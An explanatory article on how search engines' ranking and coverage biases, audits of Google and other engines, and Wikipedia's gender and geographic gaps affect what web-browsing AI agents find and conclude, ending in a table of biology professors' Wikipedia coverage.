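# How the ranking and coverage biases of search engines shape the judgments of web-browsing agents

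## How a web-browsing agent gets its evidence

A web-browsing agent is a language model that issues its own search queries, opens pages, decides when to stop, and then answers a question or acts for a user. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude work roughly this way when they search. The model sees the web only through a retrieval layer, which consists of a search engine's index, its ranking of pages, the snippets it shows with them, and the tool that fetches a page. If that layer favours some kinds of source or lacks others, the agent's conclusions can be biased even when the model itself is not.

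Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) built WebGPT, an early web-browsing agent, by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3 to operate a text-only browser. At each step the model received the question, the text at its current place on the page and a record of its past actions. It then issued one command: send a query to Microsoft's Bing, follow a link, find a phrase, scroll, go back, quote a passage or stop. When it wrote its answer, the only page text available was what it had quoted. The model learned the commands from about 6,000 human demonstrations, and the team used about 21,500 human comparisons of answers to train a second model to predict which answers people prefer. The basic loop has changed little since. OpenAI's current documentation for its web search tool lists three actions: search, open a page, and find something in a page.

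### From the written page to the list of results

A web-browsing agent can find only evidence that somebody has written down. University economists, employers' associations, trade unions and newspapers all publish on the contested question of whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment, but in very different amounts and languages. If nobody has studied a country's labour market, there is no evidence from that country for the agent to find.

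A crawler, a program that follows links and downloads pages, then has to reach the pages that exist. Google warns site owners that not every page gets through crawling, indexing and serving. Its crawler skips pages that the owner has disallowed and cannot reach some that need a login. When several pages have similar content, Google picks one to represent the group. It also does not guarantee that it will index any given page. A wage study behind a journal's login may therefore be missing from the index while a press release about it is included.

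Publishers make part of this choice themselves, in a file called robots.txt that asks crawlers to stay out. Among sites with such a file, 60.0% of reputable news sites completely block at least one AI crawler, against 9.1% of misinformation sites, according to *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025). But many AI crawlers only gather training text, so blocking them affects what future models learn rather than what search returns. Of the 70 large publishers covered in FT Strategies' *Robots.txt as strategic intent*, 39 fully block OpenAI's training crawler and only 16 fully block its search crawler. The share of reputable news sites lost to search is therefore probably well below 60%.

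The search provider, the company whose search interface the agent calls, ranks the remaining pages. Google uses hundreds of factors, which can include the user's location, language and device, so the minimum-wage question may bring up different pages in Seattle and in Berlin. The agent's developer can also influence the results at this stage. Anthropic's documentation describes settings that let developers cap the number of searches, set a location, and either restrict results to a list of domains or block some. Nakano and colleagues removed every result from Reddit and Quora so that WebGPT could not copy answers from them, but this also removed two large sources of lay opinion.

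A search gives an agent a short list of results. In *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026), each search returned up to ten, each with a title, an address and a snippet, the short text shown before anyone opens the page. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of four chatbots, found similarly short lists in ordinary use, from 5 results per query on DeepSeek to 14 on ChatGPT. Ten domains supplied 21% of all ChatGPT's results and 32% of Grok's. Reddit and YouTube dominated the results on both, yet neither site appeared at all in Claude's. An agent asking about the minimum wage could therefore find shop workers' own accounts on one platform and none on another. Differences in what each chatbot's users ask might explain some of the gap, but are unlikely to explain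 a complete absence. It is not possible to tell from the conversation logs whether the search provider, the developer or the sites themselves caused it.

### What the agent reads, and when it stops

A search engine's biases can affect a model's answer only if the model searches. When Amani and colleagues sent the same 1,000 prompts to four models, GPT-5.3-chat searched the web on 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. The developer's written instructions explain part of such differences. The older o4-mini searched on 634 prompts with its own instructions and 478 with GPT-5.3-chat's. But GPT-5.3-chat rose only from 140 to 169 when given o4-mini's instructions, so the model itself seems to matter more than the instructions.

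The model also chooses the wording of the search query. Nearly 80% of the user prompts in the donated conversations had more than 20 terms, while almost all of the agents' queries had fewer than 10 to 15, so the model has to leave out some of what the user wrote. "Minimum wage job losses" and "minimum wage employment studies" are both fair compressions of a question about the minimum wage and jobs, but they will probably return different pages. The user's phrasing may also carry over into the search. In a small test with 60 questions, Nakano and colleagues found suggestive evidence that WebGPT was wrong more often when a question assumed a conspiracy theory or misconception was true.

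After searching, agents open very few pages. Selvam and Ghosh ran an agent with three search providers, and it averaged 2.3 to 2.7 searches and 1.0 to 1.3 attempts to fetch a page per question. Depending on the provider, it opened no pages for 19 to 35 of the 100 questions and had only titles and snippets to go on. Agents can also leave a page unopened when it contains the right answer. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) tested agents that were given a wrong hint with the question. The model Qwen3.5 gave the hinted answer in ten runs. Its searches had returned the page with the right answer in eight of those runs, and it had opened that page in three. Another model, Nemotron, gave the hinted answer 21 times and never retrieved the right page. These numbers are small, but they show that an agent can give the same wrong answer whether or not its searches found the right page.

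Even when an agent opens a page, the model may not receive the evidence it needs. Many systems pass the model extracted passages instead of the whole text, and the extraction can drop the relevant passage. *Programmatic Search Agents* (2026) calls this loss the evidence-delivery gap.

An agent's earlier results may influence its later searches. In *Agentic Search in the Wild*, Ning, Long and colleagues (2026) studied 14.44 million requests that agents sent to a research search service. On average, 54% of the new words in a follow-up query had already appeared in results returned earlier in the session, though this overlap does not prove that the agent took the words from those results. Only 9% of follow-up queries broadened the search, while 32% nearly repeated the previous query and returned largely the same documents. If an agent's first results on the minimum wage came mostly from employers'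 associations, a follow-up search would therefore have a fair chance of returning much the same list.

The agent stops searching and writes its answer when the model judges that it has enough evidence or when it reaches the developer's limit. Most of what it retrieved goes uncited. ChatGPT cited 13% of the addresses its searches returned, and Grok cited under 2%. The cited pages came from more popular domains than the results as a whole. Amani and colleagues also found that 14% to 53% of the claims in answers by ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were supported only by results that the answer did not cite. A reader who checks the footnotes therefore sees only a selection of what the agent retrieved. Nakano and colleagues had earlier raised the concern that human raters who reward convincing references could train a model to pick convincing ones, whether or not they represent the evidence fairly.

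### How this differs from pasted-in documents and from a person searching

In one-shot retrieval, an older and simpler design, software fetches documents once for the user's question and pastes them into the model's input. A poor ranking affects only that one retrieval, and the model has all the fetched text in front of it. An agent sees short previews of the results and must take a separate step to open each page, so the order of results seems to influence it more. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, swapped two documents on the first page of results and detected more wrong answers in nine of ten models when the misleading document came first. When they supplied all the evidence at once, they detected an effect of order in only one model. The comparison is not clean, because supplying everything also removes the model's choice of what to open.

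People search less persistently than agents. Human search logs average 1.7 queries per session, and 77.6% of sessions contain a single query, against 48% in the agent logs of Ning and colleagues. *A Picture of Agentic Search* (2026) found that an agent tends to change the query or resubmit an old one where a person would ask for more results. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) found that the top positions in a list they can see had little pull on most models and a stronger pull on humans. Search companies have long used people's clicks to infer what they found useful, but the logs of agents' requests contain no such signal.

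### Ranking bias, coverage bias and the baseline

A one-sided list of search results can come from coverage bias or ranking bias. Coverage bias is a systematic lack of material about some people, places or views, either on the web itself or in the search engine's index. Ranking bias is a systematic tendency to place some kinds of source above others of equal merit. Measuring either bias requires a baseline distribution of sources or subjects to compare against.

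*Quantifying Search Bias* (Kulshrestha, Zafar and colleagues, 2017) quantifies the distinction for political searches on Twitter. If we apply its method to the minimum wage, a page scores +1 if it reports job losses and −1 if it reports none. Suppose that ten equally good studies exist, five on each side, so the baseline is 0, but the index holds only three that report losses and two that report none. The average score of the indexed studies, called the input bias, is (3 − 2)/5 = +0.20. Since the baseline is 0, the coverage bias for this question is also +0.20.

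Now the engine ranks the five. To give higher ranks more weight, the method averages the scores from the top result down to each rank, then averages those averages.

| Rank | Score of the page | Average down to this rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | +1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.33 |
| 4 | +1 | 0.50 |
| 5 | −1 | 0.20 |

The output bias is the average of the right-hand column, 0.61. Ranking bias is output bias minus input bias, or 0.61 − 0.20 = 0.41. If the same five pages were ranked in the opposite order, the output bias would be −0.23, so a ranking can hide a gap in coverage or even reverse the direction of the bias.

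The calculation leaves some things to judgement. Establishing a systematic tendency requires an average over many queries. The formula does not account for the quality of the pages, and few people would object to the 0.41 if the top two were simply the better studies. The weights, which run from 46% of the total for the top page to 4% for the bottom one, are a guess about human attention and may fit an agent badly. The choice of baseline matters most. If seven of the ten good studies had found no losses, the baseline would be −0.4, and the same index would have a coverage bias of 0.6.

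### What "values" can mean

If an agent repeatedly tells users that a higher minimum wage reduces employment, people might say it has pro-business values. That phrase could mean any of three things.

An agent's answer may lean one way only because the search results it summarises do. This is inherited bias, and it changes when the search results change. Or the model may have learned in training to trust, say, business newspapers over union reports. This is a source preference, a tendency to favour some sources when content, quality and position are equal. Or the agent may be pursuing a goal, from training or from the user's request, and choosing queries and pages because they lead towards a certain conclusion or outcome.

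An experimenter can distinguish inherited bias from source preference by changing one thing at a time. If the agent's answer changes when it gets a balanced set of results, or the same set in reverse order, its lean came at least partly from the results. If its choice follows the publishers' names when only those are swapped and the text and position stay the same, it has a source preference. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) uses this kind of name swap, with items that meet a request equally well. The two can interact, since a preference for business newspapers has no effect on a list that contains none and may look like inherited bias once they appear. A lean that remains after all these changes must have another origin, such as an opinion learned in training or a goal.

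An agent's goals are harder to identify. An agent set on a conclusion might respond to a balanced list of results by searching until it found support, so its search record would be better evidence of its goal than its answer. Goals are easier to study when the user states them. In *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026), an Anthropic agent's runs shared 41% of their search words when the stated priority was the same and 33% when it differed, but the sources it found and cited did not differ detectably. An OpenAI agent showed no detectable change in its search wording or cited sources. A goal could presumably affect how an agent weighs its evidence without changing its list of sources much.

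WebGPT's answers showed an American bias, but nobody tested what caused it. Nakano and colleagues collected 64 answers to the question "What does a wedding look like?" Twenty contained the word "America" or "American", and only four focused on another named culture. The team listed several possible causes, including the model's training text, the search data, the contractors who had supplied demonstrations and ratings, and the researchers themselves. The model usually described Vietnamese weddings when asked about them, so it could find such pages. Either the general query returned mostly American pages or the model picked them out of a mixed list. Running the same question on results drawn evenly from several countries would have helped to tell which.

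## Audits of search engine rankings

Researchers outside a search company cannot inspect its index or ranking code, so they study its results. In a search audit, they send an engine a chosen set of queries, record and classify the results, and compare them with a baseline. Most audits cover the results people see, usually on Google. They are also relevant to web-browsing agents, because an agent's search tool depends on the same sort of index and ranking.

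### How an audit works

An audit's results can depend heavily on its choice of queries. Trielli and Diakopoulos (2019), in *Search as News Curator*, studied Google's Top Stories box, a panel of news links on the results page. They took 188 search terms from Google Trends, which lists stories many people are looking up, and kept only news with a broad effect on society. Their findings therefore describe only the news of November 2017. Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, examined what an undecided voter would find in the week before the 2024 European and US elections. They used queries that named no party or politician, such as "who should I vote for", because a query that names a party mostly returns pages about that party.

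Auditors have to control for location and search history. Damião and colleagues ran automated browsers that typed at human speed, started afresh for every query and connected through household internet addresses in five European countries and 15 US counties. This makes results comparable between places, but they don't reflect any real person's search history. Auditors can instead recruit people, as in *Auditing the Personalization and Composition*, where 187 participants installed a browser extension that ran political searches in their own browsers. People who agree to this may not resemble other users. The automated browsers are probably more like agents, since many agents search without a personal history, but a search tool for agents may not return the same results as the public website.

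The data auditors collect also limits what they can conclude. Trielli and Diakopoulos collected the three articles visible in the Top Stories box once a minute for 24 hours per search term, and nothing from the rest of the page. Damião and colleagues recorded the addresses and headlines on the first page of results but did not judge their tone, so a headline attacking a party counted the same as one praising it.

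Classifying the sources is harder, because there is no agreed political score for a website. *Auditing Partisan Audience Bias within Google Search* (Robertson, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) scored each site by the relative shares of registered Democrats and Republicans who posted links to it on Twitter. Trielli and Diakopoulos used a similar score based on Facebook data. These scores measure who shares a site, which is only a rough guide to how slanted its reporting is. They also miss small outlets. Only 187 of the 727 news sites in the Top Stories data had a score, although those 187 accounted for 74.1% of all appearances.

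Finally, auditors must choose a baseline to compare the results with. Damião and colleagues describe an early method, by Mowshowitz and Kawaguchi, that compared each engine with the average of several. This method can identify an unusual engine but cannot detect a bias that all the engines share. Other auditors compare the results with everything published on the topic, with opinion polls, or with an equal share for every party. Auditors who use different baselines can reach very different conclusions from the same results, as a dispute over local news shows.

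### Large outlets and local news

Trielli and Diakopoulos found 678 news sources in the Top Stories box, but the top 20 received 52.1% of all appearances. CNN, *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* alone received 23.0%. Concentration varied widely between searches. For "Rex Tillerson", then the US Secretary of State, 38 sources appeared, but two of them received 75.2% of the appearances. For each of four small-town or specialist stories, only three sources appeared, in equal shares. Hernandes and Corsi (2024), in *Auditing Google's Search Algorithm*, later found significant concentration in Google's news results in Brazil, the UK and the US, so the pattern is not limited to the US or to 2017.

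Concentration alone does not prove a ranking bias. CNN has more reporters than a county newspaper and covers more topics, so it would appear more often under almost any ranking. In *Auditing local news presence on Google News*, Fischer, Jaidka and Lelkes (2020) examined whether Google puts local outlets at a disadvantage. They collected 12.29 million Google News results. According to the Annenberg School's *Google News Prioritizes National Media over Local*, the team searched for 32 topics, such as "school board" and "climate", in each of the 3,141 US counties.

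Searches on local topics returned more local outlets than searches on general topics. But national outlets tended to come first, according to the team's newspaper article *How Google is hurting local news* (2020). In searches for "early voting" shortly before the 2020 election, only 20% of the top ten results came from local outlets, and the first result was a national outlet almost 74% of the time. Searches from counties with many local outlets were no more likely to return local results than searches from counties with none.

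Evan Magnusson, a Google economist writing in a personal capacity, reanalysed the data in *Local news in Google News* (2021). He disputed the team's use of the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when every outlet gets an equal share, to 1, when one outlet gets everything. Fischer and colleagues had pooled the results from all counties and obtained 0.825. Magnusson instead calculated the coefficient within each county and averaged the values.

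| Searches | Pooled across counties | Average of the counties |
|---|---|---|
| All 32 topics together | 0.825 | 0.69 |
| Local topics | 0.668 | 0.289 |
| General topics | 0.807 | 0.456 |

A simple case shows why the two methods differ so much. Suppose every county has one newspaper, and each search there returns five articles from that newspaper and five from CNN. Within any county the two outlets have equal shares, so the coefficient is 0. If we pool the same results across all 3,141 counties, CNN has half of them and each newspaper has a tiny fraction, so the coefficient rises to 0.50.

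Magnusson's method seems better for judging how Google handles a local search, since people looking up the weather in Boston don't need the forecast for Sacramento. But it leaves out any outlet that never appears in a county's results, so a newspaper that Google never shows there does not raise the coefficient. Neither figure shows which outlets rank first. Reading from the original charts, Magnusson estimated that local outlets supplied at least half of the first five results for every local topic except weather, but agreed that their share was smaller near the top than further down. Fischer and colleagues published a reply in 2022. The smaller share near the top could matter more to an agent than the average share across all results, because agents open so few pages.

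### Political lean

About 62% of the appearances that Trielli and Diakopoulos recorded in Google's Top Stories went to outlets that left-leaning users preferred to share, and 11% to outlets that right-leaning users preferred. The rest went to outlets with no score for political lean. To estimate how much of the lean came from Google, they counted articles on the same topics in GDELT, a database of news from around the world. Among articles from outlets with a score, 69% were left-leaning in GDELT and 76% in Top Stories. Most of the lean was already in the supply of news, and Google's selection added about seven percentage points. The comparison is rough because 84% of GDELT's articles came from outlets without a score.

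The order of search results can shift a page's political lean in the opposite direction from their selection. Robertson, Jiang and colleagues found that results near the bottom of Google's pages leaned further left than those near the top, so giving higher positions more weight moved a page's average lean to the right. A reader who opened only the first result would thus have seen somewhat more right-leaning content than one who read the whole page.

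Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing the Partisanship of Google Search*, scored how partisan the vocabulary was in web pages and in the snippets Google made from them. They found that the snippets were generally more partisan than the pages, for both left-leaning and right-leaning queries. An agent that answers from snippets alone cannot correct for this by reading the page, as a person can.

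The 2018 audit found little evidence that search engines create the filter bubbles many people feared, in which personalisation shows users mainly what they already agree with. In *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022) then compared what Google showed people with what they chose to read. A browser extension saved the results pages from the ordinary searches of 276 volunteers in 2018 and 459 in 2020, and the team also collected records of the sites they visited. The version *Nature* published in 2023 had samples of 275 and 418 people, according to Northeastern University.

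The team scored news sites from −1, for sites that only Democrats shared, to +1, for sites that only Republicans shared. The table gives the difference between the average strong Republican and the average strong Democrat.

| What the team measured | Gap in 2018 | Gap in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News in their Google results | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Results they clicked on | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| All the news sites they visited | 0.206 | 0.134 |

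Google showed the two groups fairly similar news, but the groups differed in which news they chose. Differences in their queries and demographics explained much of the small gap in what Google showed them. Unreliable news sites appeared on only 2.05% of results pages in 2018 and 0.72% in 2020.

These findings concern differences between users and don't show whether the results everyone shares lean one way. *More of the Same*, an audit with 1,598 US participants, found that Google and other platforms strongly homogenise their top results. That is reassuring about filter bubbles, but it also means that any lean in the shared results reaches nearly everyone. The same would apply to agents that send similar queries to one search provider. However, *Digital Gatekeeping* (Damião, Reis and colleagues, 2025) found that search engines still personalised their results on the Israel-Palestine conflict.

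Recent audits disagree about the direction of the shared lean. *Social and Political Framing in Search Engine Results* (2025) used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news outlets, and found that Google and DuckDuckGo favoured centre and left-leaning sources, while Bing returned more right-leaning ones. Damião and colleagues instead counted which parties and politicians the results mentioned. They found that Google over-mentioned Europe's radical right by 32 percentage points compared with the previous election, 30 compared with polls and 17 compared with news coverage. Media attention to these parties thus accounts for roughly 13 of the 30 points. Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo also over-mentioned the radical right.

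In the United States, Google's results mentioned the two parties about equally. But when the queries asked about the most important election issues, 83% of the issues in its results mattered more to Republican voters. Excluding the economy, which matters to most voters, the figure was 62%. Results from the other three engines were more balanced. Answers from Microsoft's Copilot, a chatbot with live web access, covered issues in much the same proportions as Bing's results. This is consistent with Copilot inheriting bias from Bing, though the US sample had only 77 chatbot answers, from Copilot and ChatGPT combined.

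The two audits are compatible because one measures the lean of outlets and the other counts mentions of parties. A left-leaning newspaper that runs many critical stories about a far-right party would push the first measure to the left and the second to the right. The audits also used different queries and dates. An outlet's lean matters more if an agent relies on the outlet's judgement, and the number of mentions matters more if the agent is drawing up a list of parties to consider. We cannot determine from either audit why the engines differ. Damião and colleagues mention user engagement, search demand, better search engine optimisation by some groups and deliberate adjustment as possible causes, but their data cannot separate them.

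### Whose country and whose face

Geography produces larger imbalances than US party politics. For *Digital hegemonies*, Ballatore, Graham and Sen (2017) searched for 188 capital cities on local versions of Google and recorded where the pages in the results came from. According to Graham's summary of the paper, the United States supplied over half of the first-page results for 61 countries. Only eight African countries had a majority of locally produced results. A search for "Accra" on Google's Ghanaian site returned pages from six countries, five of them in the Global North.

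The study's models suggest that wealth and internet access alone do not explain the differences in local content between countries. The strength of a country's scientific publishing predicted local content best, perhaps because the institutions that support research also support other publishing. At least two mechanisms probably contribute. Poorer countries produce fewer web pages, which is a coverage bias, and Google tends to favour pages that many others link to, which makes it hard for a little-known Ghanaian site to rank highly. The study covered only capital cities, and smaller places may well have even less local material.

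The right baseline for judging bias is not obvious. Danish results for Copenhagen also came from six countries, five of them in the Global North, and few people would call that a bias against Denmark. Nor are local pages always more informative, since a foreign page about Accra may be accurate and a local one may be a hotel advertisement. But an agent that answers questions about a city almost entirely from foreign sources is likely to learn more about visitors' concerns than about residents'.

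For *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) searched Google Images for the word "person" in the main language of each of 37 countries and counted the men and women in the first 100 pictures. Countries with greater gender inequality had more male results, with a standardised coefficient of 0.47. Three months later, they found much the same with 52 countries. About 90% of the pictures were of men in Hungary and Turkey, compared with about half in Iceland and Finland. In Belgium, about 70% were of women.

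They then tested whether such images influence people. American participants saw image results for four unfamiliar occupations, such as peruker (wigmaker). Some sets of images showed 90% men and others were evenly split. Before seeing the images, participants mostly expected a man in each job. Afterwards, they named a woman as the more likely worker 58% of the time for jobs with evenly split images and 31% of the time for jobs with mostly male images. They also chose a woman more often when hiring for the jobs with evenly split images.

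Unlike the experiments, the comparison between countries does not show cause and effect. Pictures on the web in a less equal country may contain fewer women, Google may rank pictures of men higher there, or both. Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, found that the growth of images online makes gender bias worse, which suggests that the available pictures contribute to the bias.

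### How rankings move people

People click more often on results near the top of the page, and Trielli and Diakopoulos cite research showing that people also judge a result more relevant when it is higher up. Because a good search engine puts better pages first, researchers cannot separate the effect of position from that of quality using click counts alone, and have to change the order of the results themselves.

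The best-known experiments of this kind are five that Epstein and Robertson published in 2015, with 4,556 participants in the US and India. They reported that biased rankings could shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more, and called this the search engine manipulation effect. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a later paper in the same series, gives a range of 20% to 80%.

Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, repeated the design on other topics, using data from 2016. In the first experiment, people without strong views about artificial intelligence read a short paragraph for each side and said which side they favoured. They then had up to 15 minutes to use a mock search engine, which listed the same 30 real web pages for everyone but in one of three orders. One group saw the pages most favourable to artificial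 intelligence first, a second saw the reverse order, and a third saw the two sides alternate.

The number of people who favoured the side that their ranking promoted rose by 25.0% in the first experiment, 30.9% in one on fracking and 17.8% in one on whether people are born gay. These percentages are relative to the number who favoured that side beforehand. In the first experiment, 124 of the 246 people with a biased ranking favoured the promoted side beforehand and 155 did afterwards, a rise of about 13 percentage points, from 50% to 63%. Epstein's team used the equivalent measure for votes in the 2015 study, so "20%" there does not mean that one undecided voter in five changed sides.

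The content of the pages also had an effect, as people who saw alternating results in both the AI and fracking experiments moved somewhat towards the critical side. Comparing each biased group with this control group would therefore estimate the effect of order better than comparing opinions before and after.

Critics have mostly questioned what the effect means outside the laboratory. The Daily Beast's *Could Google Rig the 2016 Election?* noted that all 60 comparisons in the 2015 study went in the predicted direction, which makes chance an unlikely explanation, but asked how such large effects could be consistent with elections being hard to swing. Zweig's *Watching the watchers* pointed out that Epstein had cited the 80% figure in articles and interviews, although it applied only to some demographic groups. Real voters also hear from friends, television and campaigns, and many have already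 made up their minds. The experiments are good evidence that order can influence people who know little about a topic and have one source of information, but much weaker evidence about election results.

An agent researching an unfamiliar question may resemble those participants more than a real voter does, since it too may have only one search engine to learn from. Researchers have rearranged agents' search results to test whether models respond to order in the same way.

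Searching can mislead people even when nobody has manipulated the ranking. Many media literacy courses advise people to check a dubious story by searching the web. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) tested this advice in five experiments and found that searching could make false stories seem more believable. One plausible reason is that the distinctive words of a false story mainly match pages that repeat it. An agent that copies a user's mistaken wording into its query could have the same problem.

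The effect probably depends on what the search returns. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people watched misleading videos and then searched for information about them, and their average rating of the videos' credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9. The pandemic had by then produced a great deal of corrective material, while a false story that has just appeared may have attracted little. The two results are therefore compatible, but they mean that advice to search before believing a claim is not safe for every claim.

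### The dispute over what counts as bias

If rankings influence judgements, it matters who decides them and by what standard. Lucas Introna and Helen Nissenbaum argued that ranking embeds political choices, because a company decides which sites become visible. On their view, a ranking can be objectionable even if nobody intended to favour anyone. Damião and colleagues credit them with first drawing attention to the social implications of opaque, commercially driven algorithms.

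The legal scholars Eric Goldman and James Grimmelmann replied that every useful ranking must favour something. A search engine that listed all pages on the minimum wage in random order would be neutral but almost useless. For example, ranking by links favours established sites, and ranking by date favours newspapers over research. In the Top Stories box, 83.5% of appearances went to articles less than a day old. Favouring such recent articles is sensible for breaking news but would exclude nearly every study of minimum wages.

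This reply shows that demanding a ranking without preferences is unreasonable, but not that all preferences are equally defensible. People who search for news usually want recent articles, so a preference for recency serves them. The benefit to users in Accra is much less clear if foreign pages outrank equally good Ghanaian ones because more sites link to the foreign pages. Introna and Nissenbaum's concern therefore still applies to the narrower question of whether a particular criterion serves the people who search.

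Auditors can test for ranking bias if they define it by comparison with sources of equal merit. The disagreement then shifts to what counts as merit and which baseline to use. Fischer and colleagues thought that local outlets deserved more prominence because local journalism supports democracy, while Magnusson thought that Google should return what users were looking for. More data would not resolve this disagreement, though it could establish how often the two aims conflict.

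### Neural rankers and machine-written text

Ranking bias is easier to identify when the documents being compared say the same thing. Many newer search systems use dense retrieval, in which a neural network turns the query and each document into a list of numbers, and the system ranks documents by how closely their numbers match the query's. In 2024 Dai and colleagues reported that these systems can rank text written by a language model above human text with nearly the same meaning, which they called source bias. They also built Cocktail, a test collection that pairs documents from existing retrieval benchmarks with machine-written counterparts.

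*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) reviews several proposed explanations for rankers' preference for machine-written text. Rankers and language models have similar architectures, so machine-written text might be easier for a ranker to represent. Rankers may also favour text with low perplexity, meaning text whose words are easy for a language model to predict. If either explanation were sufficient, we would expect nearly all neural rankers to show the preference, however they were trained.

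Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, tested whether rankers prefer machine-written text, using human and machine-written versions of two collections, one of scientific claims and one of questions people had typed into Google. Rankers not yet trained on examples of relevant documents showed no uniform preference for machine-written text. Further training on MS MARCO, a large public collection of search queries and relevant passages, consistently shifted the rankers towards machine-written text. Training on machine-written text produced a pronounced preference for it.

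The original effect is therefore real in some rankers, but it does not seem to be inherent to dense retrieval. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* proposes an explanation that fits these results. In the training examples, relevant passages differ from irrelevant ones in style as well as content, so the ranker learns to use style as a shortcut for judging relevance. It then favors machine-written text, which has more of the style found in the relevant passages.

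These experiments used research rankers, and commercial search engines combine many other signals, so the size of the effect on Google or Bing is unknown. If an agent's search tool relies on such a ranker, an employers' association could move its minimum-wage report higher in the results by having a language model rewrite it, without adding any evidence.

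## Measurements of what Wikipedia and the web leave out

An agent cannot find a person or place that nobody has written about, even if the search ranking is perfectly fair. Researchers have studied this coverage bias closely on Wikipedia. Its articles and their editing histories are public, and its sister project Wikidata stores facts about people and places in a form that software can count. Pew Research Center (2026) describes Wikipedia as one of the top sources in Google's search results and notes its use in training language models. Wikipedia's gaps could therefore affect an agent through what it finds in a search or through what its model learned in training.

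### Kinds of gap

The research team at the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, reviewed more than 250 references for *A Taxonomy of Knowledge Gaps for Wikimedia Projects (Second Draft)* (2020). The team defines a knowledge gap as a disparity in what the projects cover or in who reads and writes them.

| Where the gap lies | Example | Usual way of counting it |
|---|---|---|
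| Readers | About 75% of readers are men | Surveys of visitors |
| Contributors | Men are an even larger majority of editors | Surveys of editors |
| Subjects | Fewer than 20% of biographies were about women | Gender entries in Wikidata |
| Places | Articles cluster in the United States and Western Europe, and in cities | Map coordinates attached to articles |
| Languages | Eleven languages hold almost half of Wikidata's text | Names and descriptions in each language |

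These gaps can cause one another. To write for Wikipedia, people need internet access and must know that the site exists and that anyone can edit it. Different groups drop out at each step. Losing readers can also discourage the remaining writers. When China blocked the Chinese-language Wikipedia in October 2005, contributions from people who were not blocked fell by 42.8%.

By this definition, a gap is only a difference. The taxonomy does not set a correct share for any group or fully explain what causes the gaps.

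### Women's biographies on English Wikipedia

On 20 June 2026, 20.38% of the biographies on English Wikipedia were about women (435,186 of 2,135,812), up from 15.53% in October 2014. The 2026 figure comes from WikiProject Women in Red, a group of volunteers who have written missing articles about women since 2015.

Women's share of Wikipedia biographies rises slowly because so many biographies already exist. Women accounted for 28% of the net growth in biographies in 2025, but their share of the total rose only from 20.01% to 20.27%. If all 64,114 biographies added that year had been about women, the share would have reached only 22.4%.

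The count includes a biography only if a person or program has created a matching Wikidata item and recorded the subject's gender, according to the metrics page of Wikipedia's WikiProject Women in Red. So the early figures were incomplete. One paper counted 1,445,021 biographies in October 2014, but the usual counting tool did not reach that number until 2017. The long upward trend is probably real, but its starting point is uncertain.

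Athletes explain much of the current gender gap in biographies of younger people. In a 2023 analysis by the Wikipedia editor Andrew Gray, women were 24.5% of the living people born in the 1990s who had biographies. About 85% of all the people in this group were athletes, and only a fifth of the athletes were women. Women were 50.5% of the rest. Athletes matter much less for older generations. Leaving them out raises women's share among people born in the 1950s only from 21.1% to 24.7%.

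Whether 20.38% is too low depends on the baseline. Half of all people are women, but far fewer women than men have held the positions that make people famous. Koren therefore argues in *Women are somewhat under-represented on the English-language Wikipedia* that the expected share should rise as an encyclopedia becomes less selective. Koren examined five lists of the topics Wikipedia editors considered most important. Women made up 5.4% of the 203 people on one of the shortest lists and 16.8% of the 14,645 people on the longest. Koren extended this trend to two million biographies and got an expected share of about 25%.

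Koren calls the extrapolation "rather pseudo-scientific". Wikipedia's own editors also compiled the lists, so the lists may share the bias they are meant to reveal. Another possible baseline is the written record available to editors. *Biographical articles in scientific literature* found that women's share of the subjects of biographical articles in academic journals rose until about the 1970s and then stayed near 20% until 2014.

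| Baseline | Expected share of women | Shortfall on English Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| World population | 50% | 30 percentage points |
| Koren's trend | about 25% | 5 points |
| Journal biographies since the 1970s | about 20% | none |

The right baseline depends on the question. The population baseline shows how well Wikipedia reflects human lives. Finding out whether Wikipedia's editors add a bias of their own requires a baseline closer to the written record, but that record was also shaped by who got jobs, prizes and obituaries.

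### Professors as a baseline

David Alvarez-Ponce and Niveda Iyengar of the University of Nevada, Reno, compiled a census of 5,825 biology professors at 146 leading US research universities in 2024 and searched for each one on English Wikipedia. *Female biology professors are now more likely to have a Wikipedia page* (Dolan, 2026) reports that they found biographies for 197 of the 2,104 women (9.36%) and 278 of the 3,721 men (7.47%), so women were 25% more likely to have one.

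The same 475 biographies show women as under-covered or over-covered, depending on the baseline. Women are the subjects of 197 of them (41%), and men of 278. If the baseline is equal numbers, women are short by 81 biographies. But women hold only 36% of the posts, and if they had biographies at the same rate as men, they would have about 157, which is 40 fewer than they do have.

The breakdown in WIA Report's *Women Biology Faculty Are More Likely Than Their Male Peers to Have* (2026) shows that the advantage is larger among senior professors. The figures below for assistant professors come from subtracting the other ranks from the totals.

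| Rank | Women's share of posts | Women with a biography | Men with a biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant professor | 46.9% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Associate professor | 38.5% | 3.13% | 0.87% |
| Full professor | 30.1% | 19.42% | 12.66% |
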